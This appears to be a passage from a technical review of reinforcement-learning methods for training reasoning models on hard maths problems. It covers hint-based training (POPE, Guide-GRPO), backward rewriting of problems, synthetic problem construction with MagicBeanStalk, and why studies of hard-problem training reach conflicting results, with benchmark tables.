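Hints helped most on the hard problems, and they offset much of the harm from mixing in easy ones. When the training mix included about 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard set was 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without. The model trained on the hard set, so it may have memorised some of the answers, but memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the gains on HMMT.

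Fine-tuning the model to imitate the same solutions in full was far less effective. It gave a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard set and lowered AIME pass@1 to 33.9%, well below the starting model's score. The solutions were written by people, whose writing is very different from a reasoning model's, and imitating them disrupted the model's own way of reasoning.

POPE's main limitation is that it needs existing solutions, which textbook and competition problems often have but open research problems do not. The model must also be good enough at following instructions to use a partial solution. Qu and colleagues expect the method to fail when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because no partial solution would then lead it to succeed.

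### Hints only after failure

In June 2025, Nath and colleagues proposed Guide-GRPO, in which the model first attempts each problem without help and tries again with a hint only if every rollout fails. GPT-4o wrote the hints from reference solutions, with instructions to suggest a general approach without revealing the steps.

POPE relies on skills carrying over from hinted to unhinted problems, but Guide-GRPO trains the unhinted behaviour directly. It takes a rollout that the model wrote with the hint and updates the probability of writing the same text without it. Each token's update is scaled by the ratio

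probability without the hint / probability with the hint

where the top figure comes from the model being updated and the bottom one from the model that wrote the rollout. If a token had a 50% chance with the hint but only a 5% chance without it, the ratio is 0.1. Steps that the model would hardly ever take unaided therefore get small updates. GRPO's usual clipping made training collapse after about 50 steps, so the researchers removed it.

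Their theory also shows a limit. To a first approximation, the extra benefit of a hint is proportional to

p(1 − p)^k

where p is the success rate without the hint and k is the number of unhinted rollouts. The factor (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail and the model gets a hint. If the hinted rollouts are equally informative at every p, the benefit is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 11% for eight rollouts, and zero at p = 0. The method should therefore help most with problems that the model already solves now and then.

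On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Guide-GRPO averaged 51.0% pass@1 over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO, and 70.2% pass@16, compared with 67.1%. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a longer context, its average pass@1 was 56.3%, compared with GRPO's 52.9%. These averages give each AIME, which has 30 problems, as much weight as a benchmark with hundreds. In a repeat of the 7-billion-parameter experiment with the longer context, the advantage in pass@1 shrank to 0.3 points, and Guide-GRPO did 10 points worse than GRPO on the 2024 AIME.

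The timing of hints had a larger effect. Giving a hint with every rollout lowered average pass@1 to 41.0%, barely above the starting model's 38.4%. Hinting whenever fewer than a quarter of the rollouts succeeded gave 50.5%, almost as good as hinting only when every rollout failed. A model that always receives hints gets no practice starting a solution by itself. POPE adds hints in advance without this harm, probably because it adds them only to hard problems and keeps an unhinted copy of each.

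### Rewriting problems to reason backwards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) made hard problems easier by giving the answer and asking for one of the original numbers. For example, "A rectangle has sides of 6 and 8. How long is its diagonal?" becomes "A rectangle has sides of 6 and z, and its diagonal is 10. What is z?" The researchers applied two templates of this kind to every number in each question, so a problem with three numbers could produce six new problems. The method needs only the final answer, not a written solution.

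One experiment used rewritten versions of the MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed in all eight attempts. Training on the rewritten problems led to higher scores than training on the originals on all five benchmarks, with an average of 36.9% against 30.9%. Training on the full set averaged 36.7%. Part of the gain may come from the rewritten set being larger and more varied. On the 2024 AIME, the difference between 3.3% and 13.3% is three problems.

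Working backwards can produce a question with more than one correct answer. If the original problem asks how many divisors 360 has, the rewritten one asks which number has 24 divisors. Both 360 and 420 do, but the checker accepts only 360. If the original answer key is wrong, the rewritten question also contains a false statement. Developers would need to check that each new question has a single answer before using it.

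### Building new problems from the operations a hard one needs

Lu and colleagues (October 2026) use the solution of a hard problem to guide what the model practises. They first tested the idea without any training, on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt. For each, a stronger model wrote a simpler problem that used some of the same operations. With the simpler problem and its worked solution in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Luck explains only a small part of this, because a second try without any example solved just 9.5% of a larger set of previously unsolved problems.

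MagicBeanStalk uses this idea to create training data. A stronger teacher model solves the hard problem and divides it into two or three smaller, easier ones, which it may divide again. The method keeps a division only if at least one weaker model does better on the original problem after seeing the smaller ones with their solutions. The teacher then writes new, somewhat harder versions of the smallest problems and combines them, level by level, into a new full-size problem with the same structure as the original. The new problem enters the training set only if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct response finishes within the token limit.

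| Training of gpt-oss-120b | Eight benchmarks, 16,000 tokens | Eight benchmarks, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3% | 75.9% |
| Existing problems with mixed results | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| Teacher's direct variations on existing problems | 66.4% | 75.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk problems | 69.6% | 77.4% |

MagicBeanStalk gave the best result at both limits, but its gain over the starting model fell from 8.3 points at the shorter limit to 1.5 at the longer one. As with the filter, much of the gain at the shorter limit probably came from finishing more responses within it. The gain held up better on 47 very hard competition problems, where accuracy with 32,000 tokens rose from 16.2% to 27.1%.

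The model also improved on the original hard problems, but much less than when the prompt included an example. After training, it solved 25.0% of about 1,250 previously unsolved problems at least once in eight attempts. Training on direct variations gave 23.2%, so the elaborate construction added little on this measure.

The method requires powerful teacher models and a lot of computation. It can also produce problems with wrong reference answers, which caused some of the harm from hard problems in MATH. When three other models checked a sample of 150 new mathematics problems, all three rejected 8% of the answers. The filter could let some of these through, because a model that makes the same mistake as the teacher will occasionally earn the reward.

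### Why studies disagree about hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that training on hard problems helped little or did harm, while three other papers found that it could preserve or widen coverage. The table compares their methods for training on hard problems without hints or rewriting.

| Study | Which problems count as hard | Groups that produce a reward-based update | Main result |
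|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistically Interpreting* | Starting model failed all 8 attempts | Those with at least one success and one failure | Pass@1 rose slightly or fell |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Trained model rarely solved them; never-solved ones removed | Those with at least one success and one failure | Pass@128 held up or rose, then fell with longer training |
| Chen and colleagues | Current model failed all 8 attempts | Those with only failures | Pass@256 rose on harder benchmarks |
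| Qu and colleagues | Starting model failed all 128 attempts | Those with at least one success and one failure | Pass@16 rose |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on hard problems alone, HMMT pass@1 rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%, while pass@16 rose from 53.0% to 63.8%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose by 1.5 points and pass@16 by 4.1. Judged by pass@1 alone, hard problems would have seemed almost useless, although the model could solve noticeably more problems when given 16 attempts.

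How a method treats failed groups also matters. *Mechanistically Interpreting* and Chen and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems that the model had failed eight times, but the runs learned from opposite outcomes. *Mechanistically Interpreting* used GRPO, which learned only when a rare success appeared and gave that success a large weight, even if it was a lucky guess or matched a wrong answer key. Chen and colleagues discarded every group that contained a success, so their run could not reinforce lucky guesses, which is one of the main ways hard problems do harm. The two runs also differed in other settings, and nobody has yet compared the two rules on the same fixed set of problems with both pass@1 and pass@256.

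The definition of "hard" also affects the quality of the problems. Eight failures can mean that a problem is difficult, the model was unlucky or the recorded answer is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues removed problems that their trained model never solved in 64 attempts, which probably removed many with wrong recorded answers. Qu and colleagues' 128 attempts rule out most bad luck, but the problems that remain unsolved are more likely to have wrong recorded answers, because correct solutions to such problems are marked as failures.

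Longer training can reverse the result within a single run. Nguyen and colleagues' run on hard problems slightly widened coverage on OlympiadBench at first, but longer training made the model forget easier problems.
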